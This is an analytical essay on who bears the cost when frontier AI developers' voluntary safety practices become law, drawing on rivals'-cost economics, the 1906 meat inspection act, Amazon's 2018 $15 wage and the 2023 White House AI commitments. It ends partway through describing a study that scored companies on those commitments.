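# Turning AI companies' voluntary safety practices into law: who bears the cost

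## The argument and how to count the cost

Developers of advanced AI systems take some safety measures that no law requires. For example, they publish documents on how they handle severe risks, and they test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2023, legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to codify some of these voluntary practices, which means making them legal duties for every company the law covers. Most of these laws and proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, although each law sets its own threshold for who counts.

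Some frontier developers have asked for such laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and described it as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Critics find that description damning. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that should restrain it to its own benefit. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar charge when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a national transparency standard. It argued that calls for regulation from the head of an established firm deserve suspicion, because regulation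 can keep out new competitors and protect the firm's profits.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies often promote standards that "mirror their own internal practices", knowing that competitors with different architectures or fewer resources will struggle to comply. Legislators accept these standards because they lack expertise and have to get it from the companies.

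The argument is at its strongest when it assumes no bad faith at all. Suppose that:

1. Company A already follows a safety practice, and would go on following it whatever legislators did.
2. Company B competes with A, does not follow the practice, and has no staff, tools or procedures for it.
3. A asks for a law that requires the practice, and the legislature passes one.

A then does what it would have done anyway. B has to hire people, build the tests, write the documents and perhaps delay a release while it does so, using money it could have spent on competing with A. B bears this cost even if A sincerely believes in the practice and the practice is a good one, and A gets some public credit for having asked for the law.

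In this example A is the leader and B the laggard, though a company can lead on one practice and lag on another. A rule like this is a cost shift if its added cost falls mainly on the proposer's rivals because the proposer already complies. Supporters describe the same rule as a raised floor, a higher legal minimum that brings laggards up to a level worth requiring of everyone. A law can be both a cost shift and a raised floor.

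The critics' case mostly holds even if the rules' supporters act in good faith. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why using Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on principle and illegal sellers supported because the bans brought them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. The advocates can be wholly sincere, and some of the developers may share their worries, but the rules their coalition produces still tend to burden smaller firms and newcomers.

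### The practices at issue

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic has had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Its separate framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by the AI or loss of control over it. That framework sorts model capabilities into tiers and explains the company's protective measures. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 also published frameworks around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to Wildeford's essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the summit.

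A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Much of the work of producing a card is the testing, and a company that has run no tests has little to report.

In outside testing, a developer gives a government institute or a specialist firm access to a model, often before release, so that people with no stake in the launch can look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. An independent auditor instead checks whether the developer complies with its framework or the law.

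Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting them means restricting which employees can access them, watching for intrusions and, at the highest level of security, defending against foreign intelligence services.

Companies use incident reports to inform a public authority, and sometimes the public, about serious failures. To file them, a company needs a way to notice failures, a person to decide which ones qualify, and a procedure fast enough to meet a deadline.

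Other voluntary practices could also be made law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers nine, including labels for AI-generated material, controls on training data and monitoring for misuse. Costs differ between practices. Writing up tests that a company has already run takes staff time, whereas serious protection of model weights affects how the whole company works. A general claim that codifying voluntary practices is cheap or expensive therefore means little unless it specifies which practice.

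### Raising rivals' costs

Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for gaining an advantage by making competitors' operations more expensive instead of improving one's own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) provides the standard model. The paper is about antitrust law and compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its competitors give up. A predatory pricer loses money now in the hope of a gain later, whereas a firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain at once. Its rivals soon cut their output, even if they stay in the market, and the firm can then raise its price or sell more. Salop and Scheffman mention regulation as one method, and their example of a measure that may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it is a mandatory product standard.

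Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. At each price the small competitors sell as much as they want, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand, which economists call its residual demand. Suppose the dominant firm can bring about a rule that raises costs in the industry. The rule is profitable for the firm if, at the output it was already selling, the price customers will pay (the height of the residual demand curve) rises by more than the firm's average cost.

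How far residual demand moves depends on the rivals and on the customers. Let *s* be the number of extra units that the rivals would supply for each extra dollar of price, and *d* the number of units that customers would stop buying. If the dominant firm keeps its output fixed, then

rise in price = rise in the rivals' marginal cost × *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Take some invented figures. The rule adds $4 to the rivals' marginal cost, *s* is 3 and *d* is 1. The price rises by $4 × 3 ÷ 4, or $3. A dominant firm whose own average cost rises by $1 gains $2 on every unit it sells, and one whose average cost rises by $3.50 loses 50 cents on every unit unless it can recover the loss by changing its output. If customers can easily do without the product, *d* is large, the price hardly moves, and the firm gets little for its trouble.

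In their follow-up, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman explicitly treat the choice between two regulations as a case of the model, and remark that a rule may be very cheap for its sponsor to satisfy while competitors' compliance costs rise sharply. So far the theory fits the critics' complaint well, but applying it to AI safety rules raises some difficulties.

A rule's effect on rivals depends partly on the kind of cost it imposes. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, point out that the traditional literature concerned variable costs, which grow with output. A safety framework costs about the same whether a model has ten thousand users or a hundred million, so a duty to publish one barely changes the cost of serving another customer, and the price mechanism in the example above would have little effect. The rule can then help the proposer mainly by pushing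 a competitor out, discouraging one from entering, or using up money and staff that a rival would have put into a better model. A duty to screen every user request for misuse, however, would make each request cost more to answer. On this reasoning, the critics' theory applies more directly to rules about running a model than to rules about publishing documents on it, and many of the practices that companies want to codify are about publishing.

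The strategy's effect on everyone else is also less clear than its name suggests. In the 1986 model, the price can fall after costs go up. The small competitors' profits can also rise, because higher production costs can raise the price they all receive, and Salop and Scheffman say it would be an error to call the conduct predatory in that case. Total welfare can rise or fall. Their welfare calculation for a regulation mostly counts effects on buyers and sellers in the regulated market. They allow for effects elsewhere but expect them to be unimportant when the rule applies only to that market. An AI safety law is meant to protect people who may never have bought anything from the developer, so the model leaves out most of such a law's purpose. (Economists use a separate set of models, of minimum quality standards, to study when a higher minimum benefits buyers.) A rule can therefore be good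 even if its proposer profits from it.

It is also unclear how often companies succeed in raising rivals' costs. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compared the theory with two well-known antitrust cases and found that the facts did not meet its requirements. They accepted the theory as valid but called its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined only two cases, neither about AI, but their result is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular rule, the rivals affected and the size of the costs before calling a proposal an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

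### The added cost to one company

The critics' argument depends on comparing what a company pays under the law with what it would have paid without it. Government economists routinely make this comparison. The EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, defined the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule, and warned its analysts that measuring against this baseline differs from comparing the world before the rule with the world after it. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) likewise defines the costs of a new legal provision as those that come on top of business as usual.

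For a safety practice, let *c* be the yearly cost of the practice, *p* the chance that the company would follow it without the law, and *a* the yearly cost of the paperwork and legal exposure that the law brings with it. With the law, the company pays *c* + *a*. Without the law, it would have paid *c* with probability *p*, so *p* × *c* on average. The difference is the added cost:

added cost = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *a*

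The figures in the table below are invented. They assume that a practice costs $40 million a year and that paperwork and legal exposure add $3 million a year.

| Chance of following the practice without the law (*p*) | Expected yearly cost without the law | Yearly cost with the law | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $43 million | $3 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $43 million | $23 million |
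| 0 | $0 | $43 million | $43 million |

A company that was certain to keep the practice pays $3 million more, which is the critics' "almost nothing." If the company had only an even chance of keeping it, the law costs the company $23 million a year, more than half of what it costs a company that would never have adopted the practice. The critics' argument is weakest where it infers *p* from "it already does this." That phrase describes the company today, whereas *p* concerns what the company would have done without the law in each year the law is in force.

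Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the law keeps commitments from being "abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". It was writing about responsible labs in general and did not say that it expected to abandon anything itself. But this reason for the law holds only if some of the companies now following the practice might stop, and for any such company *p* is below 1. A proposer cannot consistently claim both that the law keeps it from dropping the practice and that it would never have dropped it. Critics who think that AI companies' safety promises are empty have to assign the proposer a low *p*, and so must accept that the law will cost it real money.

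*p* also tends to be lower for later years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader has a 10% chance each year of dropping the practice and never resumes it. In the first year *p* is 0.9 and the added cost is $7 million. By the fifth year *p* is about 0.59 and the added cost is about $19 million, and by the tenth the added cost is about $29 million. A law that seems to cost its proposer nothing when it is signed can therefore become expensive later, when the proposer would most want to drop the practice.

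Nobody can observe *p* directly, so an estimate for an AI law should give a range. The EPA's guidelines suggest using more than one baseline when no single prediction of what would happen without the rule is reasonable. The agency did this in 2019, when it could not tell how much states would keep protecting their waters after a federal repeal. Under the same guidelines, the baseline also includes other regulation that is certain to come. A developer that must already publish a framework under European rules therefore has a *p* close to 1 in California, whatever its attitude to safety, and a second law with the same content adds little for leaders or laggards.

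The formula also separates two complaints that critics often treat as one. The first is that the law helps the leader at the laggard's expense. It does, because it ends the disadvantage the leader had accepted by choosing to spend $40 million on something its competitor did without. But in the table both companies end up paying $43 million, so the laggard is no worse placed than the leader. The second complaint is that *c* itself is higher for some companies. If the law copies the leader's procedures so closely that a company organised differently must spend $60 million a year on them, that company pays $63 million against the leader's $43 million, and continues to do so after it has caught up. Dickinson's remark about competitors with different architectures is a complaint of this second sort, and it is a reason to draft the duty more loosely rather than an objection to having one.

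The size of *c* matters as much as *p*. Anthropic has said that transparency, if done thoughtfully, can be "low-cost, high-impact". If the cost is low for every company, laggards also pay little, and there is little cost to shift. A critic can answer that publishing is cheap only for a company that has something to publish, and that a laggard must first pay for the tests and safeguards. This seems right for system cards. It is less clear for frameworks, because a law may require only that a company state its approach, however minimal. In either case, the laggard will have one-off setup expenses, which a yearly formula leaves out.

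A company's size affects its burden separately from whether it already follows a practice. Compliance has substantial fixed costs, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes, so a small company pays more per dollar of revenue than a large one, even if it has followed the practice for years. Exempting small companies removes that burden, while a rich company that has never adopted the practice still pays (1 − *p*) × *c* + *a* in full.

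### What a full complier still pays

Even at *p* = 1 the cost *a* remains. The European Commission's typology helps to see what goes into it. The Commission distinguishes the adjustment costs of changing one's activity to fit the rule, which for a safety practice are mostly *c*, from administrative costs, regulatory charges and the costs of enforcement, such as inspections and litigation. A company that has nothing to adjust can still run up the rest. For a leader on AI safety the additions are mainly these:

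- Penalties. A company that misses its own voluntary target suffers some embarrassment. Under SB 53, by Anthropic's summary, a developer that fails to honour the commitments in its framework faces monetary penalties. A careful company has a smaller chance of a fine than a careless one, but large organisations make mistakes, and a regulator may read a vague duty differently from the company's lawyers.
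- Liability for false statements. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would make it an explicit violation for a developer to lie about compliance with its framework. An honest company then has to check sentences that it used to publish freely, and lawyers will probably want some of them shorter and vaguer.
- Record-keeping. It is one thing to run a test and another to be able to prove two years later that one ran it, on which version of the model and with what result.
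- Loss of the freedom to change course. A company can amend a voluntary policy on the day it finds a better method or decides that the old one costs too much. A legal duty may require it to give notice, publish reasons or wait for the law to change.

Part of the last item is already in the formula. If the company would have dropped the practice to save money, the term (1 − *p*) × *c* counts what it loses by having to continue, and adding the same loss to *a* would count it twice. *a* should include only the loss to a company that wants to keep the practice but in a different form, say by replacing an outdated test. Anthropic limits this loss by keeping its SB 53 framework as a compliance document and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary one, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. This does mean it has a second document to maintain.

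The generality of the duty also affects the size of *a*. Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, such as an obligation to follow a specified testing protocol, from principles, such as an obligation to make systems safe. Rules give a company more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles let each company comply in its own way, which should lower *c* for a rival organised differently from the proposer. They also make everyone less sure what the regulator will accept, which raises the legal exposure in *a*. A leader with a large legal department may handle that uncertainty more easily than its competitors, so it may keep some advantage even under principles.

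### Trying a practice before requiring it

Supporters of codification can accept all of these calculations and still reject the critics' conclusion. Some company has to try a practice first, and that company will nearly always have the lowest added cost when the practice becomes law. If a low cost to the proposer were reason enough to reject a law, legislators could only require practices that no company had tried.

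Wildeford describes the route from voluntary trial to law as an ordinary one. In aviation's early years, airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation for federal regulation. In his account of AI, a single company first writes an internal policy, then companies and governments agree on broader pledges, and the practices that prove workable become common. If too few companies follow them, or if they turn out to be insufficient, legislators can make them binding and add requirements that no company had volunteered. The voluntary stage provides evidence that a rule will work before anyone has to obey it. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as an example of the danger of regulating without such evidence. Its full environmental reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy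 projects.

Wildeford adds a respectable reason why leading companies might want a law. Each may prefer that the whole industry be careful but fear being careful alone, because a competitor that skips the precautions moves faster and spends less. A law that binds every company removes that fear. But a leader with this motive would lobby for the same law as one trying to raise its rivals' costs, and both would be pleased to see the laggards pay, so the lobbying alone does not reveal a company's motive.

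He also notes that common practice can have legal force without a statute. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a laggard that ignores a widespread precaution takes a legal risk. To the extent that this risk would lead the laggard to adopt the practice anyway, its *p* is above 0 and a new statute costs it less than the full $43 million in the invented example.

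Wildeford himself acknowledges that the aviation comparison has limits. Aviation had decades to work out its standards, while AI capabilities change greatly within two or three years, and an industry can only learn from its failures if it survives them. Schuett and colleagues propose a compromise between waiting and prescribing. Policymakers would require high-level principles soon, let companies keep working out the detailed practices under close supervision, and make the duties more specific as the practices mature. Schuett and colleagues expect developers to be the best source of new safety practices, but assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

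Dickinson's objection still has force against this last assumption. A voluntary trial can show that a practice is workable, but the companies choose what to try, and they may prefer practices that cost them little or are easy to defend in public. His main illustration is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators hurried it through to head off a privacy ballot initiative backed by a wealthy property developer, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that suited the industry. Dickinson grants that nobody need have acted in bad faith and that the law did expand users' rights. The case is also a poor match for the charge against Anthropic, since the technology companies were softening a law that others wanted, not asking the state to require what they already did. It does show that the content of a law can depend heavily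 on who supplies the wording. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up regulatory expertise urgently, and officials with that expertise could ask a proposer which practices it had left off the list.

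## Two cases outside AI: meat inspection and Amazon's $15 wage

Large firms outside AI have also backed laws requiring what they already did, and in two cases historians and economists have studied who paid. In 1906 the big Chicago meatpackers supported compulsory federal inspection, after federal inspectors had worked in their plants for about fifteen years. In 2018 Amazon called for a higher federal minimum wage on the same day it promised its own workers more than twice the existing minimum.

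### The export trade and the 1891 law

In the 1870s and 1880s three Chicago firms, Armour, Swift and Morris, learned to slaughter cattle on a disassembly line and ship the meat in refrigerated railcars. Critics called them the Beef Trust. Their cheap chilled beef displaced local slaughterhouses, some of which saw that an inspection rule could hurt a competitor. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures for laws requiring inspection of live animals. Minnesota banned the sale of fresh meat unless state officers had examined the animal within 24 hours before slaughter, a condition that beef slaughtered in Chicago could not meet. The federal Circuit Court for northern Illinois held the law unconstitutional in *Swift v. Sutphin* (1889).

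The packers' other problem was the bans that Germany and other continental European countries imposed on American pork between 1879 and 1881, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a parasitic infection people catch from undercooked meat. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) reports that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The packers could not get the bans lifted by vouching for their own meat, because Germany wanted the American government to inspect it.

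The packers hesitated at first because asking for inspectors might look like admitting their meat was unsafe. In 1884 Emery Storrs, who worked for them, proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' expense, but Congress did not adopt it. By 1889 they wanted taxpayers to pay. An 1890 law covered salted pork and live animals for export, and foreign governments objected that it left out carcasses. In March 1891 Congress required export animals to be inspected before and after slaughter. Inspection was optional for meat sold across state lines.

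The Department of Agriculture decided where to send its inspectors and spent most of the money on the larger firms. These firms paid no fee for the government stamp, which, by Newman's account, let them charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product. Several countries lifted their bans, and meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

Inspection cost the large packers money because they took the loss when an inspector condemned a diseased animal, while a small firm without an inspector could sell the same meat. The large packers wanted the inspection stamp, but they avoided some of these losses by secretly selling condemned meat in the domestic market, and in 1895 Congress introduced penalties for doing so. In the added-cost formula, the packers' *p*, their chance of keeping up the practice without a law, was therefore well below 1.

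### The 1906 law and who paid for it

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's packinghouses, with scenes of diseased animals and poisoned rats. Meat sales fell. In May the Senate passed a meat inspection bill by Albert Beveridge, an Indiana Republican, but the House rewrote it before President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 30 June.

| | 1891 law | Beveridge's bill | 1906 act |
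|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of meat for export | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Inspection of meat sold across state lines | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Sanitary rules for plants | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dates on canned meat | No | Yes | No |
| Who paid for inspection | Taxpayers | Packers | Taxpayers |

The 1906 act also extended inspection from carcasses to processed products and preservatives. It exempted farmers who slaughtered on the farm and retail butchers supplying their own customers, and it did not apply to meat sold within a single state. Even in 1944, federal law covered only 68% of American meat output.

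Kolko argues in *The Triumph of Conservatism*, a revisionist history from 1963, that the fight was over the terms of inspection rather than whether to inspect. He says the large packers immediately accepted Beveridge's bill except on two points, the dates and the cost of the inspectors. James Wadsworth, who chaired the House Committee on Agriculture, sided with them on both. Beveridge protested that an industry with so much to gain from inspection ought to pay for it, but the House held firm and he gave way. Congress set aside $3 million for inspection, compared with a previous peak of $800,000.

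This arrangement saved the large packers the most money, because they would have paid the most if the government had charged a fee for each animal. It may also have hurt small packers. The department had a fixed budget and had to ration its inspectors, so when it thought a firm was too small to justify one, it made that firm stop selling across state lines. A small packer might have preferred paying a fee to losing its interstate customers.

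### Did the packers want the law?

Kolko calls the big packers "warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors". Much of his evidence comes from the House hearings of June 1906, where the packers' representative, Thomas Wilson, said they had always favoured extending inspection. But Wilson testified after public confidence had collapsed, when any packer had a reason to publicly welcome inspectors.

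Newman is a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and dislikes the law as much as Kolko does. But he thinks Kolko exaggerates how much the packers did to bring it about. In his account, reformers and politicians proposed a bill that threatened the packers, who fought it until their allies changed it, and only then supported it. One of those allies, the Chicago congressman William Lorimer, vowed that the committee would never approve Beveridge's version. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the packers warmly welcomed the bill, so Newman's account seems more accurate on this point.

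The two accounts largely agree on who was to bear the cost. Wilson told the committee that small uninspected firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost nothing to condemnations, and he asked Congress to bring them under the same inspection. The large packers may not have started the campaign for a law, but they used it to extend a cost they already bore to their rivals.

There is a separate dispute about the 1891 law. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links it to the fears of local slaughterhouses and of the farmers who sold livestock to the packers. On this reading, the large firms were the target of the pressure for regulation, not its source. Libecap also found no evidence that a domestic health threat was a main reason for the law.

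Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, dispute this. They point to a House committee report of December 1890 that named six diseases and parasites as dangers to people who ate meat, and to repeated warnings from veterinarians in the four years before the law. They agree that the threat to exports was the immediate cause of the law, but add that the threat arose because American inspection had fallen behind what other countries already required. This makes it hard to separate the packers' commercial interest from the public's interest in safe meat, since the foreign customers were asking for a real health measure.

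### What small packers and the public paid

Small packers had to rebuild their plants to meet the new sanitary rules, while the large firms' more modern plants needed few changes. Small packers that received inspectors also began to lose condemned animals, but this only put them in the same position as the large firms, which had had such losses since the 1890s. George McCarthy, a meatpacker, complained in 1910 that the law required separate machines for jobs that one machine used to do. Those machines were a fixed cost, so they burdened a small plant more than a large one, even after the small plant had caught up with the rules.

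According to Newman, the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. This would be a drastic effect, but Newman does not compare the figures with an official count of packing plants, and he says the department increased the number of plants it inspected. A packer could also leave the interstate trade without closing, by selling only in its own state. His evidence that small firms complained and had expenses the large ones avoided is stronger than his evidence on how many disappeared.

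The large packers did well for a time. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to over 9% in 1910. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter grew from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, though the war had greatly increased demand for their exports by then. By 1929, after refrigerated trucks had begun to move slaughtering away from Chicago, their share had fallen to 58%, despite any advantage the law gave them.

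Consumers paid higher prices, by three to five cents a pound, or about a quarter of the price, according to the industry, which had an obvious interest in a high estimate. In return, consumers got meat that was less likely to be diseased. Olmstead and Rhode report that from 1906 to 1916 federal inspectors condemned 288,000 cattle for tuberculosis, and more than 500,000 hogs. Newman answers that thorough cooking kills the bacteria, and he cites a commission of doctors and veterinarians that thought several of the condemnation rules were stricter than health required. He also quotes small slaughterers who said that some customers preferred cheaper, lower-grade meat. That may have been true of taste, but it is a weak argument about disease, because shoppers could not see in a trimmed cut the signs of disease that an inspector had seen in the carcass.

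Olmstead and Rhode also have a slant. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's later book on the same federal officials "unabashedly upbeat" about government regulation. Olmstead and Rhode's most alarming figure is an estimate that the cattle form of tuberculosis killed about 15,000 Americans a year around 1917, but most people who caught it got it from milk, which slaughterhouse inspectors did not check. The public probably gained from meat inspection, and even Newman accepts that it improved the quality of meat. Neither side has shown that the gain required shutting small firms out of interstate trade.

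### Amazon's $15 minimum

In October 2018 Amazon announced that all its American workers would earn at least $15 an hour from 1 November. According to Amazon's *New $15 minimum wage is effective beginning this November 1*, the raise would benefit more than 250,000 employees and over 100,000 seasonal workers, and would also apply to temporary staff hired through agencies. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, said the company had listened to its critics and encouraged competitors to do the same.

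Amazon cut other forms of pay at the same time. It phased out share grants to hourly warehouse and customer-service workers and ended their incentive pay tied to targets. It said that these workers would still receive significantly more in total, and that those already earning $15 would also get a rise. The cuts made the net cost to the company lower than the wage rise alone suggests, but Amazon gave no figures for the savings, so the difference is unknown.

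Some of that cost was probably coming anyway. Pisani and Chapman (2018), in *Amazon ups hourly wage to $15, will advocate for higher pay*, reported that Amazon had faced political and economic pressure to raise pay. Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, told The Counter that the labour market had made higher wages necessary. Unemployment was around 4%, and Amazon was about to hire up to 100,000 people for the holidays. If Mitchell was right, Amazon would have paid something near $15 whatever Congress did, and a law at that level would have cost it very little. Its competitors faced the same labour market, so part of their cost would not have been due to a law either.

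In the same announcement, Amazon said it would lobby Congress to raise the federal minimum wage of $7.25. It did not ask for $15 at that point, saying only that $7.25 was too low and that Congress should decide the details. The figure matters because a $9 minimum would have cost most of Amazon's large competitors little, while a $15 minimum would have been expensive for many of them.

If Congress had set the federal minimum wage at $15, the added cost to an employer would have depended heavily on where it operated. Good Morning America reported that large employers in New York City already had to pay $15 by the end of 2018 and that California's minimum would reach that level by 2023. Washington had the highest state minimum at the time, at $11.50. A shop in a state that followed the federal minimum could legally pay less than half of what Amazon paid. *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt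 and Weil, 2024) reports that Walmart, Amazon's most obvious rival, raised its company-wide minimum to $12 only in 2021.

Their payroll data also suggest how much a federal law might have cost Amazon's competitors. At the big retailers that adopted a $15 minimum, 60% to 80% of hourly workers had earned less than $15 before. The average local operation had to raise its hourly pay by about 11% to meet its company's new minimum. A competitor with a similar workforce would have faced a similar increase under a federal law, while Amazon had already raised its pay.

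Amazon would still have given something up under a federal $15 minimum. Derenoncourt and Weil found that the rate at which workers left fell by about 15% at retailers that adopted a $15 minimum. Presumably, some of that drop occurred because those retailers now paid more than employers nearby. A federal minimum would have removed that difference, and Amazon would have lost some of the benefit it got from raising wages. The added-cost formula leaves out the advantage a company gets from following a practice that its competitors don't.

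### Had Amazon's rivals already followed?

A competitor that already pays $15 loses nothing when $15 becomes the legal minimum. The cost of that minimum to other employers therefore depends partly on whether they had already raised pay in response to the raises at Amazon and other retailers.

Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages*, at first concluded that large retailers' company minimums had raised wages at other employers. They studied the minimums at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco, using millions of online job advertisements, employee surveys and a government household survey. NBER's summary, *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages* (2021), reports that when Amazon's advertised wages rose by 10%, those of other employers in the same area rose by 2.3%.

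The researchers have since withdrawn this finding. They had only a few advertisements for many combinations of employer, occupation and area, so the recorded wage could be unusually low by chance. The next few advertisements would then tend to show a higher wage even if the employer had changed nothing. The original method wrongly counted this effect, called mean reversion, as a response to Amazon. The researchers corrected for it with placebo tests, in which they checked for an "effect" at times when no company had raised its minimum, and the spillover disappeared.

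Derenoncourt and Weil then repeated the work with better data. A credit bureau gave them payroll records for more than 4,000 firms with about 18 million hourly workers, covering January 2013 to August 2023. They studied 20 increases in company minimums at five retailers, each with more than 150,000 workers. For each area they calculated how far the retailer's existing pay fell short of its new minimum:

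gap = hourly raises needed to bring every worker up to the new minimum ÷ total hourly pay before the increase

If the new minimum is $15, the gap is 50% in an area where everyone earns $10 and 25% where everyone earns $12. If a retailer's policy pushes up wages at other firms, those wages should rise more in areas where the retailer's gap is large. Derenoncourt and Weil measured the gap three to six months before each increase, so that any mean reversion would show up before the increase took effect and they could distinguish it from the policy's effect.

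At the retailers, wages rose by almost exactly the amount predicted from the gap, a little over 10% for the $15 minimums. They found no detectable change in wages at other employers within six or twelve months. They then looked only at workplaces that had recently exchanged workers with the retailer, where competition for staff should be strongest, and could rule out an effect larger than 0.2%. In the published version, Derenoncourt and Weil (2025) describe the spillovers a little more cautiously as "small, often economically negligible".

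Their explanation is that the retailers kept more of their workers and so had less need to recruit. Other firms hired fewer people away from them but found enough elsewhere without raising pay. The credit bureau did not identify the companies, so the estimate is an average over five large retailers, not Amazon's effect alone. The study also does not show that competitors kept their old wages permanently. Companies announced new or higher minimums 23 times in 2021 alone, when workers were scarce, and Derenoncourt and Weil warn against concluding that the practice failed to spread nationally. They do reject the idea that competition with a nearby retailer caused it to spread.

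The corrected result supports the critics' view of a law passed soon after Amazon's announcement. Amazon had not led competitors to start closing the gap, so they would still have faced most of the cost. By late 2021 some had raised their pay for other reasons, and the same law would have cost them less. But the result also gives supporters of a higher minimum wage their best argument, because Amazon's example did little for people who worked elsewhere.

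Congress had not passed a $15 minimum by 2024, when the federal minimum was still $7.25, so competitors did not have to pay the higher wage and the public did not benefit from a federal rule. Derenoncourt and Weil estimate that voluntary minimums at the largest retailers raised pay in more than three million jobs. A federal law would have reached many workers whom those policies missed. The retailers' experience is a poor guide to whether some of those workers would have lost their jobs, because the retailers chose their own minimums and when to introduce them, while a $15 law would also have bound small employers in the poorest parts of the country.

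## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House, and nine others later joined them. Researchers then scored all sixteen on the public evidence that they had kept each commitment. The scores give a rough idea of which companies would have borne the cost if Congress had written the commitments into law at the end of 2024, and the list varies a good deal by commitment.

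### What the companies promised

The July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to:

1. test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against intruders and disloyal employees;
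4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. label AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do and how they tested them;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

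The companies intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. So the companies signed knowing that the administration wanted to turn at least some of their promises into law.

The July and September texts differ in which models they cover. In July, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded everything the seven companies were selling, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so Cohere's next flagship would count even if it was much less powerful than GPT-4.

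A federal law with the July scope would have bound only companies at the frontier. The September scope would also have covered smaller developers, for which fixed costs are a heavier burden. However, the White House softened the September text by adding that responsibilities depend on a company's role and that testers should concentrate on the risks relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

Lawyers who commented in 2023 doubted that signing would change much. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies would already be testing models before release, and that several already published some information about them. *Busy Week in AI* (2023), from the law firm Proskauer, described the commitments as reflecting current safety practices. If that was right, *p* (the chance of following a practice without a law)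 was close to 1 for the signatories, and a law would have added little more than paperwork and legal exposure.

### How the sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments themselves. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and restricts access to employees who need it.

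Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

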